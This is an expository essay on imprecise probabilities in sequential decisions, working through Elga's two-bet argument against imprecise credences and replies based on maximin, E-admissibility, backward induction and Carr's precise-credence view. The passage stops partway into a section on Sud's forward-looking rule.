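# Imprecise credences in sequential decisions: exploitation and consistency when evidence arrives in stages

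## Ranges of probability and rules for acting on them

An imprecise credence is a degree of belief represented by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, gives the example of rain in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. Most people would put the probability somewhere in the middle, but it is hard to see what could fix it at 0.424 rather than 0.425. Bayesianism, the orthodox theory of rational belief, represents a person's opinions by a single probability function, which assigns one number between 0 and 1 to every claim she considers. Theories of imprecise probability use a set of such functions. Doubts about the single number go back at least to George Boole in the mid-nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Philosophers, statisticians,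 economists, engineers and computer scientists now work with imprecise models.

A person with one probability for each claim can calculate which option has the highest expected value. If she has a range instead, the low end may favour one option and the high end another, so she needs a further rule for choosing. The difficulty grows when she faces several decisions in a row. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that no acceptable rule handles even two simple bets correctly.

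### Why thin evidence might call for a range

The best-known case for imprecise credences comes from Elga (2010), *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, which argues against them. Elga starts with a biased coin that has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses. Confidence in heads on the next toss should be very close to 0.83. He then asks whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even. There is almost no evidence, yet 0.5 is plainly about right. Finally, a stranger in the street pulls three objects out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Elga asks how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste. There are no relevant statistics or symmetries to use. Any particular number, such as 0.54, seems arbitrary, and it is tempting to answer with a range such as 0.1 to 0.8.

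The philosophers whom Elga quotes treat the range as the correct response to such evidence. Isaac Levi holds that a person may refuse to name a number after judging, clearly and coolly, that any number would be arbitrary. Peter Walley regards lack of information as the most important source of imprecision, and James Joyce thinks indefinite evidence should be represented by a spread of values across all the probability functions that the evidence does not exclude. On this view, thinking faster would not narrow the range. Weirich likewise says in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection cannot make up for missing information.

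Joyce supports the view by distinguishing the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is). A precise believer gives heads 0.5 both for a coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed, so her credence alone does not reflect how much better she knows the first coin. An imprecise believer can give 0.5 to the first and a wide range to the second. Defenders of precise credences usually reply that the difference appears in how the two credences respond to further tosses, since one more head hardly changes the first but changes the second a good deal. That is true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it does not justify preferring to bet on the coin one knows.

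In an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first preference requires that red be more probable than blue. The second requires the opposite, because both bets include yellow. So no single probability function fits both choices. However, some later experiments found this pattern less often than textbooks suggest, and some economists explain it as a sensible suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged it. Even if the pattern is common, it need not be rational.

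Another argument for ranges is that they let a believer suspend judgement. If a bet has expected value *e* for a precise believer, the other side of the same bet has expected value −*e*, so she must find at least one side acceptable, however little she knows. A range allows her to decline both. Defenders of precision answer that 0.5 already expresses neutrality or, as Miriam Schoenfield holds, that evidence always supports some exact number, which thinkers with limited abilities can be excused for missing. The toothpaste case weakens the first answer, because 0.5 is no better supported there than nearby numbers. It is less effective against the second. In sequences of decisions, however, the freedom to decline both sides of a bet causes most of the problems for ranges.

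### Credal sets

Levi's name for the set of probability functions that represents such a person's opinions is a credal set. If P is the set, her imprecise credence in a claim X is the collection of values that its members give to X:

P(X) = { p(X) : p in P }

Joyce pictures the set as a committee in which every member has exact opinions and the person believes whatever the members agree on. Exact opinions can also lead to ranges. Someone who gives 0.6 to one claim and 0.7 to another, without knowing how the two are related, can conclude only that the probability of both being true lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

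The set of probability functions contains more information than the ranges derived from it. In Ellsberg's urn, the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but every function in the set makes them sum to 2/3. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the marble is blue and another pays $1 if it is yellow. Each ticket alone has an expected value anywhere from $0 to about $0.67, but the pair is worth exactly two thirds of a dollar according to every function. Someone who simply added the two ranges would value the pair at anywhere from $0 to about $1.33, and would miss that the tickets are a hedge for each other. Elga accepts that sets are the better representation, but he speaks of intervals because his argument does not depend on the difference.

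Mathematicians usually also assume that a credal set is closed and convex, which means that it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members. Including the averages makes no difference under a rule of choice based only on worst cases, as Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, but it can change the result under a rule that depends on whether some member of the set favours an option.

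### Three rules of choice

The standard rule for a precise believer is to choose the option *a* with the highest expected utility, Eₚ(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s). The sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, p(s) is the believer's probability for *s*, and u(a, s) is the value of the option's result in that state. From here on, value means money.

If an agent applies this rule to a number picked arbitrarily from the range, the best option can depend on which number is picked, as Troffaes (2018) shows in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. In his example, the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, and an agent has six options. One option is best if the probability is below 0.4, another if it is between 0.4 and two thirds, and a third if it is above two thirds.

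Three rules take the whole set into account. Write A for the available options.

- Maximin: choose the *a* in A for which the minimum of Eₚ(a), over all p in P, is highest.
- E-admissibility: *a* is permissible if there is some p in P such that Eₚ(a) ≥ Eₚ(b) for every *b* in A.
- Maximality: *a* is permissible unless there is some *b* in A such that Eₚ(b) > Eₚ(a) for every p in P.

Suppose a person's probability for a claim H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and she can buy a ticket that pays one dollar if H is true. At a price of *c* dollars, buying has expected value p(H) − *c* and declining has expected value 0. Under maximin, she judges buying by its lowest expected value, 0.1 − *c*, so she buys only below 10 cents. By the same reasoning, she would issue such a ticket only for more than 80 cents, and between the two prices she does neither. Kosoy derives the general rule that a maximin agent values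 a ticket at its prize times the lowest probability of winning. Under E-admissibility, she must buy below 10 cents and must decline above 80. In between, buying has the higher expected value under some probability function in her set and declining has the higher expected value under another, so she may do either. Maximality permits the same choices as E-admissibility here, as it always does when there are only two options.

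The rules differ when she has a third option. Suppose she can choose one of three free offers, which are the ticket that pays a dollar if H is true, a ticket that pays a dollar if H is false, and 45 cents in cash.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on H | 10 cents | 80 cents | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
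| Ticket on not-H | 20 cents | 90 cents | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Cash | 45 cents | 45 cents | required | forbidden | permitted |

Whatever the probability of H, one of the tickets has an expected value of at least 50 cents, so no probability function in the set ranks the cash first. E-admissibility therefore rules out taking the cash. Maximin requires taking it, and maximality permits it because neither ticket is better than the cash according to every function in the set. The cash is better than the first ticket if the probability of H is low, and better than the second if it is high.

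She could also toss a fair coin to decide which ticket to take. Before the toss, this option has an expected value of exactly 50 cents according to every function, since ½ × p(H) + ½ × (1 − p(H)) = ½. All three rules now rule out the cash, and maximin recommends the toss. Randomising can raise the worst-case expected value for someone with imprecise credences, although it never raises the highest expected value available to someone with precise ones.

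Maximin is sometimes described as a game against an opponent who picks the most harmful probability function in the set, though Kosoy stresses that the opponent is only a way of representing aversion to uncertainty one cannot quantify. Maximin is attractive because it nearly always gives a definite answer, while the other two rules often permit several options and provide no way to choose among them. Its drawback is a strong bias towards safety. E-admissibility is closer to the idea that motivated credal sets, since it treats no function in the set as more authoritative than another.

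Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that the rules share two features. Each agrees with ordinary expected utility when the credal set has only one member, and each rejects an option if every function in the set ranks it below the same alternative. An imprecise believer who chose only once, from a complete list of everything she might do, would therefore never pick an option unanimously ranked below another on the list.

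### Choosing in stages

Most people decide one thing, wait, and then decide the next. A decision tree represents such a situation as a branching diagram. At choice nodes the agent decides which branch to follow, at chance nodes events outside her control determine the branch, and each path ends in a result. A plan specifies what she will choose at every choice node she might reach. She can rank whole plans at the outset, or she can apply her rule to the options at each choice node when she reaches it. Both approaches lead to the same result for a precise believer who updates her opinions in the standard way, but they can lead to different results for an imprecise one. Elga notes that, for this reason, Teddy Seidenfeld and his co-authors distinguish sharply between the sequential and non-sequential versions of a problem.

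A small tree is enough to show it. Our agent holds the ticket on H and follows E-admissibility. At the first node she may sell it for 40 cents. If she sells, she comes to a second node, where she may buy it back for 41. There are three plans:

1. Keep the ticket.
2. Sell it and hold the cash.
3. Sell it and buy it back.

The last plan leaves her with the ticket and one cent less than she started with. It has a lower expected value than keeping the ticket under every function, so E-admissibility rules it out if she compares whole plans. If she instead applies E-admissibility at each node separately, she may sell at the first node, because selling has the higher expected value under functions that give H less than 0.4. She may then buy at the second node, because buying has the higher expected value under functions that give H more than 0.41. Each choice is permissible, but together they carry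 out the plan she would have to reject if she compared whole plans.

The example depends on a difference between incomparable and equally good options. If the ticket were exactly as good as 40 cents, 41 cents would be better than the ticket. But for this agent the ticket is not comparable with either sum, and adding or removing a cent doesn't change that.

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of going through a tree. A naive chooser ignores what she will later choose. Here she sells, perhaps intending to hold the cash, then considers the second offer afresh and may well accept it. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choice and adapts to it. If she expects to buy the ticket back, selling amounts to giving away a cent, so she keeps the ticket. But Mahtani points out that an agent who follows a permissive rule has no way to work out which of two permitted options she will take. An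 agent who follows maximin can work this out. In this tree she sells, because 40 cents is more than 10, and then holds the cash. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it. Having decided to sell and hold the cash, she declines the second offer only because accepting it would break her plan. According to Elga, resolute choice theorists hold that a rational agent must sometimes follow her plan even when doing so does not particularly serve her desires at the time.

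### What exploitation can mean

Critics of imprecise credences say that the people who hold them are open to exploitation, and the word covers several distinct misfortunes.

An agent suffers a sure loss when her bets leave her worse off than if she had never taken part, however the facts turn out. For example, she might pay 60 cents for the ticket on H and 60 cents for the ticket on not-H, spending $1.20 on a pair that will return one dollar. Philosophers call such a package of bets a Dutch book. Imprecision alone does not expose anyone to a sure loss. Suppose a person never pays more for a gamble than its lowest expected value across her credal set, and take any probability function from that set. Each price she pays is at most the gamble's expected value under that function, so the total is at most the expected value of the whole package, which cannot exceed the most the package could pay.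 Troffaes states that buying prices lead to a sure loss of this kind exactly when no probability function fits them all, that is, when the credal set is empty. A sure loss for an imprecise believer must therefore have another cause, such as a more permissive way of trading or a change in her opinions between choices.

The ticket she sells for 40 cents and buys back for 41 is an example of the first. It is also the simplest kind of money pump, a series of trades in which the agent pays to return to where she began. A money pump is a sure loss that a trader can repeat. Maximin blocks this one as long as her credal set stays the same and she judges every trade by the total position it would leave her in. The rule then ranks all her possible positions on a single scale, so she will not make a series of trades that leaves her where she began but with less money.

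An agent forgoes a sure gain when she passes up a profit that was guaranteed however the facts turned out. Elga uses his two-bet argument to accuse the imprecise believer of this, and he presents it as the counterpart of a Dutch book. Compared with the best she could have done, missing a certain five dollars costs her as much as handing over five dollars. But she ends up no poorer than she began, and a bookmaker who knows how she chooses can't profit from her refusals and can at most save the money he would have paid her.

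A unanimously worse plan is the broadest of these failings. Every function in the credal set ranks it below the same available alternative, but it may still turn out better. Someone who takes the 45 cents when she could have tossed a coin for one of the tickets has chosen worse according to every function in her set, yet she will be better off than a coin-tosser whose ticket loses. She can be criticised for inconsistency, because she has gone against a judgement on which all the functions in her credal set agree, but she will not necessarily lose money, and no opponent can count on a profit from her.

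Some of these failings are worse than others, and how serious each one is also depends on two other things. The first is whether the agent could foresee it, since someone who knowingly accepts a sure loss is more open to criticism than someone caught out by an unexpected offer. The second is whether her rule requires the bad sequence of choices or only permits it. E-admissibility never requires anyone to buy the ticket back at 41 cents. Some of its defenders think that is enough to excuse it, but Elga thinks a rule is too lax if it even permits an agent to give up a guaranteed profit.

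## Elga's two-bet argument, premise by premise

In Elga's example, two bets on a proposition H together guarantee a profit of five dollars. H could be that it will rain tomorrow.

- Bet A: lose $10 if H is true, win $15 if H is false.
- Bet B: win $15 if H is true, lose $10 if H is false.

A bookmaker offers the agent Bet A. As soon as she accepts or refuses it, he offers her Bet B. If she takes both, she wins $15 on one and loses $10 on the other, so she gains $5 whether or not it rains.

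Elga adds conditions that rule out innocent reasons for refusing the bets. The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming. Her opinion about H stays the same throughout, since she neither gains nor loses evidence and does not reinterpret what she has. She cares only about money, and her utility is linear in dollars, so she has no aversion to risk as such. She also regards H as independent of her betting, which a ballplayer betting on his own game might not do.

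### Why a precise believer takes at least one bet

If a precise believer assigns H probability *p*, the expected value of Bet A in dollars is −10*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 − 25*p*, which is positive if *p* is below 0.6. The expected value of Bet B is 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 10, which is positive if *p* is above 0.4. She therefore always accepts at least one bet, and accepts both if *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. The two expected values always add up to $5, so the better bet is worth at least $2.50 to her. She need not take both. If she is 90% confident in H, Bet B is worth $12.50 and Bet A is worth −$7.50, so she does better to refuse Bet A.

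Now let the agent's probability for H range from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of Bet A then runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If she applies E-admissibility to each bet when it comes, she may accept or refuse either, so she may refuse both and end with nothing.

Elga chose a wide range only for convenience. Accepting Bet A amounts to issuing, for $15, a ticket that pays $25 if H is true, and accepting Bet B amounts to buying the same ticket for $10. Per dollar of prize, the bookmaker buys at 60 cents and sells at 40. He can make a similar pair of offers to anyone with an imprecise credence by picking two prices inside her range and offering to buy at the higher and sell at the lower. She may refuse to sell because the ticket is worth more than the higher price according to some function in her set, and refuse to buy because it is worth less than the lower price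 according to another. If she refuses both offers, the profit she forgoes per dollar of prize is always less than the width of her range. It can approach 70 cents for a range of 0.1 to 0.8, but it stays below 2 cents for a range of 0.49 to 0.51.

### The same bets offered all at once

Suppose the bookmaker lays out all four packages together and asks the agent to pick one.

| Package | Result if H | Result if not H | Expected value | Best if *p* is |
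|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | 0 | never |
| Bet A alone | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25*p* | 0.4 or less |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | 5 | from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Bet B alone | $15 | −$10 | 25*p* − 10 | 0.6 or more |

Taking both bets pays $5 more than refusing both in either case, so E-admissibility, maximality and maximin all rule out refusing both. E-admissibility and maximality allow taking Bet A alone, Bet B alone or both. Maximin requires taking both, because the lowest expected value is −$5 for Bet A alone, −$7.50 for Bet B alone and $5 for the pair.

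The trouble therefore comes from choosing in sequence. A function that gives H a probability of 0.8 favours refusing Bet A, and one that gives it 0.1 favours refusing Bet B, but no function favours refusing both. An agent who is offered the bets one at a time can follow one function at the first choice and another at the second, and so refuse both. She can't protect herself by declining to bet, as someone facing a money pump could, because the mistake here is declining both bets.

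### The premises

The two bets show only that one way of choosing can go wrong. To reach a conclusion about belief, Elga has to show that every way of choosing with imprecise credences is unacceptable. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, reconstructs the case as three constraints on rules of choice, together with the claim that no rule for imprecise believers satisfies them all. The argument then needs four premises:

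- An agent in these circumstances is irrational if she refuses both bets. Elga calls this his main premise.
- An acceptable rule must not turn a range of probabilities into exact betting odds.
- Once the agent has refused Bet A, that refusal must not affect what she may do about Bet B. This is separability.
- The rules that Elga considers are the only serious candidates.

The argument needs separability because permission to refuse each bet does not imply permission to refuse both, just as a guest may be allowed to take either of the last two slices of cake but not both. Separability requires a rule to treat someone who has refused Bet A as it would treat someone who was only ever offered Bet B. Since a permissive rule lets the second person refuse Bet B, it must let the first refuse it too. The case for separability is that the two people face the same choice. They have the same opinions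 and the same possible winnings and losses on Bet B, and they care only about money. Sud notes that treating them differently looks like reasoning from sunk costs.

Elga sorts the candidate rules into permissive, strict and global. Permissive rules, which include E-admissibility, allow the agent to refuse both bets. Strict rules avoid this by fixing exact odds. Global rules make her later choice fit her earlier one by narrowing her opinions, binding her to a plan or judging whole sequences of actions. Elga rejects all three versions of the global rule too.

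The claim that the list is complete has held up least well. Elga first classed a version of maximin with the rules that let an agent refuse both bets, but he concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that a maximin agent who foresees her own later choices escapes the criticism. Sud argues that an agent who follows a permissive rule can also look ahead, and Chandler doubts the principle Elga relies on. Maximin does not fit the classification well. It gives definite verdicts, as strict rules do, but a maximin agent has one price for buying a ticket and another for issuing it, unlike any agent with precise credences and linear utility.

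### The midpoint rule

Under Elga's example of a strict rule, an agent evaluates bets by the midpoint of her range. If her range is 0.1 to 0.8, the midpoint is 0.45, so Bet A is worth $3.75 and Bet B is worth $1.25. She therefore accepts both and collects her $5.

The objection is that the rule defeats the purpose of having a range. Under the midpoint rule, the agent should pay up to $45, and no more, for a ticket that pays $100 if the next object out of the stranger's bag is toothpaste. But she adopted a range because her evidence was too thin to support any exact probability. Elga argues that if the evidence can't fix a probability of 0.45, it would be very strange for it to fix a price of $45.

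Sud quotes a related objection from Cian Dorr. If a person with a range always acts on one probability function within it, it is hard to explain how she differs from someone who has that function as her credence. This objection depends on the assumption that a difference in belief must be able to show up in action. Someone who thinks of credences mainly as responses to evidence could reply that the two people differ in how well their opinions fit what they know. Elga's objection about the price of the ticket doesn't depend on that assumption.

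In his original paper Elga also said that the midpoint rule makes people bet as if they had precise probabilities. Sarah Moss showed that this is false, as Elga acknowledges in his corrections. Suppose, for example, that an agent is sure exactly one of three horses will win, and her credal set contains every probability function that gives each horse at least 0.1. Her probabilities for each horse range from 0.1 to 0.8, since the other two must have at least 0.2 between them. The midpoint is 0.45, so the rule tells her to value a dollar ticket on each horse at 45 cents. The three tickets together pay exactly one dollar, but their separate values add up to $1.35. No probability function gives all three horses 0.45, so no one with precise probabilities would value the tickets this way. If she judges each ticket by itself, a bookmaker can sell her all three at 44 cents each and make a certain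 profit of 32 cents.

The defect does not appear in Elga's two bets because they concern only H and its negation. If the range for H is 0.1 to 0.8, the range for not-H is 0.2 to 0.9, and the midpoints, 0.45 and 0.55, add up to one as they should.

Elga thinks Moss's correction makes the midpoint rule look even worse than he had claimed. The correction also separates two complaints that he had treated as one, since a rule can fix exact odds without making the agent bet as any precise believer would. An agent can avoid the incoherence by selecting one function from her credal set and using it for every decision, which is how Sud defines a strict rule. She then bets coherently and always accepts at least one of the two bets. But the other functions in her set no longer affect what she does, so Dorr's question of how she differs from a precise believer becomes harder to answer.

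### Whether refusing both bets is irrational

Elga admits that he has no further argument for his main premise. He asks his readers to vividly imagine an agent who knows everything about the setup and refuses both bets, and he expects them to agree that she is not perfectly rational. Sud also relies on the widespread conviction that it is irrational to turn down a sure $5. The premise requires little of the agent, since she satisfies it by accepting either bet.

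Isaac Levi nevertheless rejected it. His theory allows an agent to have value judgements under which she may refuse both bets. Elga quotes a passage in which Levi says, of a similar case, that several probability functions are permissible in both decisions, and that a rational agent need not choose what is best according to the same one each time. Levi thought this was unavoidable if rational people may have indeterminate probabilities, and that denying it would make their probability judgements too rigid over time.

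The worry about rigidity does not apply well to the two bets. A person who reconsiders her evidence between decisions should be free to judge it differently, but Elga stipulates that his agent reconsiders nothing. Levi's passage is also about distinct hypothetical situations, whereas Elga's agent knows that she will face both choices within moments. Levi's other reason is conditional. If imprecise credences unavoidably permit a rational person to refuse both bets, one can accept that result, as Levi did, or reject imprecise credences, as Elga does. Which is right depends on how strong the independent case for imprecise credences is.

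Teddy Seidenfeld once made a similar point by repeating a definition, attributed to General George C. Marshall, of a coward as someone who will not bet either on or against an event at odds of 1 to 2. Seidenfeld left open whether a gap between the odds reflects cowardice, but was sure that cowards may be rational. Caution is a good reason to refuse either of Elga's bets if it is offered alone, because each could lose $10, but not to refuse the pair, which carries no risk. When all four packages are available, maximin, the most cautious of the three rules, requires taking both bets.

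Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* gives a more radical answer. It argues that, for judging rationality, the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a range of 0.1 to 0.8 for rain. A bookmaker offers Ann only Bet A and Ben only Bet B, and both refuse. They have missed $5 between them, but neither seems to have done anything irrational. On Hedden's view, an agent who refuses Bet A now and Bet B a minute later is no more open to criticism than Ann and Ben are.

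Other people can also act against their own interests over time without an obvious lapse at any one moment. In a variant of an example by Derek Parfit, a young man gives $50,000 to left-wing causes and forty years later, having moved to the right, gives $50,000 to right-wing ones. At both ages he would rather have kept the money than made two gifts that cancel out. We may think each gift reasonable and attribute the waste to his change of politics. Elga's agent has no such excuse, because neither her values nor her opinions have changed.

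The comparison with Ann and Ben also depends on what Ann knows. If they share their money, and she knows that he will have the chance to take Bet B but may well refuse, she has a reason to accept Bet A that she would not have if she were betting alone. That reason concerns only what Ann can foresee when she chooses, so it doesn't presuppose any rule binding a person across time. So even if Hedden is right that nobody can be irrational merely for a bad combination of choices, an agent could still be at fault for how she made the first one. Hedden's view also conflicts with conditionalization, the standard principle for how new degrees of belief should fit with old ones.

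### Forgone gains and sure losses

A defender of imprecise credences might grant that refusing both bets is a mistake but deny that it is as serious as accepting a sure loss. Expected utility theory doesn't support this reply, since it treats missing out on $5 as just as bad as losing $5. The reply is more plausible as a claim that the mistake does little damage in practice, because few people will ever be offered bets that together guarantee a profit. Elga can agree, because his conclusion is about perfect rationality, which rules out the mistake however rarely it occurs.

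Another difficulty with this defense of E-admissibility is that the rule permits an agent not only to forgo $5, but also to sell a ticket for 40 cents and buy it back for 41. As long as her opinions stay the same, she can avoid such sure losses by declining every trade that the rule leaves optional. But if she applies this policy to Elga's bets one at a time, she will refuse both and miss the sure gain of $5.

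### From bad choices to bad beliefs

Even if refusing both bets is irrational, the fault could lie in the agent's choices and not in her credences. Elga reaches his conclusion about credences indirectly, by arguing that anyone who says a perfectly rational agent can have imprecise credences must explain how they constrain her actions, and that no such explanation is acceptable. Sud makes explicit the assumption that the norms for belief and action must be jointly consistent. If they are not, something must be given up, but consistency alone does not determine what. One could keep the norm that thin evidence calls for a range of credences, and reject separability or the main premise.

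Someone with precise credences can also refuse both bets. If she is exactly 50% confident of rain and always declines bets on which she might lose money, she will turn down Bet A and then Bet B. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, observes that a willingness to forgo sure gains indicates imprecise credences only on specific assumptions about how precise credences affect behaviour, such as that people who have them maximise expected utility. The refusals result from a credence together with a way of acting on it, so they can't by themselves show which of the two is defective.

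Elga claims only that perfect rationality requires precise credences, not that ordinary people should have them. He allows that some rules for acting on ranges of credences, including the maximin rule of the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, may be read as guidance for agents who fall short of this ideal. He says his argument does not count against the rules when they are read this way.

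### Precise credences for thin evidence

Elga's thesis requires an ideal agent to have a precise credence about the stranger's bag, even though no particular number seems right. The thesis is compatible with several credences being permissible, as long as each is precise. Carr gives a fuller account of what such an agent should think, but her claim is weaker than Elga's. She argues only that precise credences are always permissible, against philosophers who hold that thin evidence forbids them.

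Carr begins by arguing that the complaint about arbitrary numbers also applies to ranges. If the evidence about the bag cannot favour 0.54 over nearby numbers, it is hard to see how it could favour a range of 0.2 to 0.8 over one of 0.2 to 0.80001. A defender of ranges might reply that both ranges are permissible, but a defender of precision can then say the same of several numbers, and ranges lose their advantage. The defender of ranges might instead require the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chance is unknown. Carr remarks that she has never seen a perfectly fair coin, so this rule would make virtually all our uncertain opinions as imprecise as possible.

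The most natural solution, in her view, is to say that the edges of the range are blurred. Each function in the credal set then has a weight that depends on how well it fits the evidence. This would also deal with Elga's bets. If the weights add up to one, the weighted average of the functions is a probability function, and an agent who uses it to maximise expected utility will accept at least one of the bets. The agent also will not overpay for the tickets on the three horses, because her values for them now add up to a dollar.

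Carr argues that the weights are simply the degrees of confidence a rational person already has about which credences her evidence supports. If so, the revised theory of ranges is a complicated description of someone who has precise credences but is unsure which credences are rational. Carr allows that there may be another way to defend ranges against the charge of arbitrariness.

Carr's positive proposal follows from it. When evidence is thin, a person can have a precise credence that the next object from a bag will be toothpaste while being uncertain whether that credence is the rational one. Her state of mind is unusual because she is uncertain about what her evidence supports as well as about what is in the bag. According to Carr, an ideally rational person can have such doubt. Suppose someone has good evidence that she tends to be overconfident about a topic and equally good evidence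 that she tends to be underconfident. She may have no reason to move her credence in either direction, yet she should doubt that it is correct.

Carr tests the proposal on one of James Joyce's arguments for ranges. A factory makes coins of every possible bias, and we know nothing about the bias of the one in front of us. If we treat all biases as equally likely, the probability of fewer than 17 heads in a hundred tosses is 17/101. That is only 1/606 greater than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether we know enough to call it an unequivocal mistake to bet $100 on the die instead. Carr agrees that we may not. But she takes this to show that we should be uncertain whether our evidence justifies a credence of 17/101, and we can be uncertain about that while our credence remains 17/101.

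Some philosophers think that chances might be indeterminate, so that the chance of an event is a range, such as 0.2 to 0.5, rather than an unknown number within it. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson argue that rational credences would then have to be ranges too, since credences should match known chances. In a note to *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr replies that it is just as natural to extend this matching principle by requiring only that a credence lie somewhere inside the range, which a precise credence can do.

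The proposal does not specify which credence to adopt in the toothpaste case. Carr regards this as a consequence of the view, not an oversight, because saying that we should suspend judgement about which credences are rational and then naming them would be self-undermining. Elga's objection to the midpoint rule does not directly apply, since Carr does not claim that the evidence dictates a price of $45. But the agent still has to bet using an exact number that she cannot justify over its neighbours. Admitting this will not satisfy those who were drawn to ranges because they found it unacceptable.

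On what Carr calls the most conservative view, an agent's doubts should affect her choices only through whatever limits they place on her credence in the proposition she is betting on. An agent who follows this view will always accept at least one of Elga's bets. But if her credence in heads is 0.5 both for a well-tested coin and for one that nobody has tossed, her doubts about the second give her no reason to prefer betting on the first. Anyone who thinks that preference reasonable still has a motive for using ranges of credences, provided some rule lets her act on them without turning down a sure $5.

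## Predicting one's later choices

An agent who knows that Bet B is coming can work out what she will do about it before she answers Bet A. Game theorists call this method backward induction. The agent starts at the last choice in a decision tree, works out what she will do there, and uses the answer to assess the choice before it. A precise believer doesn't need the method for the two bets, because their expected values add up and she can judge each bet by itself. A maximin agent who uses it can end with $5 instead of nothing.

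### Maximin worked backwards

If credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, a naive maximin agent refuses each bet when it is offered, because each has a negative lowest expected value on its own. A sophisticated maximin agent reasons about Bet B first, taking into account the bet she may already hold.

| Bet A | Bet B | Lowest expected value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| accepted | accept | $5 |
| accepted | refuse | −$5 |
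| refused | accept | −$7.50 |
| refused | refuse | $0 |

If she has accepted Bet A, she will accept Bet B, because $5 is more than −$5. If she has refused Bet A, she will refuse Bet B, because $0 is more than −$7.50. She can foresee this, so her choice about Bet A is a choice between taking both bets and taking neither. She therefore accepts Bet A, and later Bet B. She needs no resolve to follow through, because accepting Bet B is then the maximin choice.

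Mahtani argues that maximin escapes Elga's objection to rules that tie later choices to earlier ones. A maximin agent who has refused Bet A treats Bet B exactly as she would if it were the only bet on offer, so she satisfies separability. She treats Bet B differently after accepting Bet A because Bet B then hedges against losing Bet A.

Elga's concession about maximin followed a long email correspondence in which Teddy Seidenfeld pressed him on closely related points. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, independently defended maximin against the objection. Elga then published the backward reasoning himself and credited all three. He added that maximin has other drawbacks, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more broadly that Elga's assumptions about rational choice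 are too strong, and that an imprecise believer can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them.

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that a maximin agent accepts at least one of the two bets, whatever her credal set's range for H, if she meets several conditions on self-knowledge. She must be certain that she will choose rationally at the second step. She must know her own credal set and be certain that its range for H will not change. She must also remember whether she accepted Bet A, and be certain beforehand that she will remember.

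The proof has two cases, depending on whether the lowest probability in the range, *a*, is above 0.4. If it is, Bet B has a positive expected value according to every function, so she will accept it even if she has refused Bet A. If it is not, refusing Bet A has a lowest expected value of at most zero, whatever she does next. Accepting Bet A has a lowest expected value of at least $5, because she can then guarantee $5 by accepting Bet B and will give that up only for something better. So she accepts Bet A.

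A precise believer doesn't need this self-knowledge, but a maximin agent's choices can be affected by mistakes about what she will do later. If she wrongly expects to refuse Bet B whether or not she accepts Bet A, the lowest expected value of accepting Bet A is −$5. She therefore refuses Bet A, and later refuses Bet B too.

Chandler objects that Elga gives no reason to hold a rule responsible for such a case. Elga's main premise does not follow from the familiar principle that one should never choose an option that is worse in every state than another, because the agent never gets to choose between taking both bets and taking neither. She controls only Bet A at the first step and only Bet B at the second. Chandler therefore proposes a weaker principle, which requires an agent to accept at least one bet if she also meets the conditions about self-knowledge. This change seems to lose little,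 because Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational agents, and one would expect such an agent to know how she makes decisions. If she refuses both bets because she has misjudged her own future conduct, the misjudgement is enough to explain what went wrong.

### Rules that leave the later choice open

The same reasoning does not work for E-admissibility. Suppose the agent has accepted Bet A. Accepting Bet B then gives her $5, and refusing it leaves her with a bet worth 15 − 25*p*, which is more than $5 if *p* is below 0.4 and less if *p* is above 0.4. Her credal set includes values of *p* on both sides of 0.4, so she may do either. She may also do either if she has refused Bet A. She therefore can't predict her second choice, and her first decision is no longer a choice between two known packages.

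Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to accept or refuse Bet B, whatever she does about Bet A. Under the function that gives H a probability of 0.8, accepting Bet A leads to $5 or −$5 with equal chances, so its expected value is $0. Refusing Bet A leads with equal chances to a bet worth $10 or to nothing, so its expected value is $5. E-admissibility therefore permits her to refuse Bet A, and later to refuse Bet B too. Chandler proves this with a credal set of two functions, one certain that H is true and the other certain that it is false. So E-admissibility violates even his weakened principle, as does maximality, which permits everything that E-admissibility permits.

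Maximin's success in the two-bet case does not depend on its caution. A rule that ranks options by their highest expected value also lets an agent predict her later choice. She sees that Bet A alone has a highest expected value of $12.50, so she accepts it and then refuses Bet B to keep the chance of that value. For Mahtani, what matters is that the rule settles the later choice. Most philosophers who favour credal sets want a rule that leaves some choices open, and they would have to give that up to use this reply to Elga.

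### Sud's forward-looking rule

Sud found a way for an agent to plan ahead when she can't predict which permitted option she will take later. The agent can consider all of those options. If one act could lead her into a bad sequence and another could not, she should choose the safe one.

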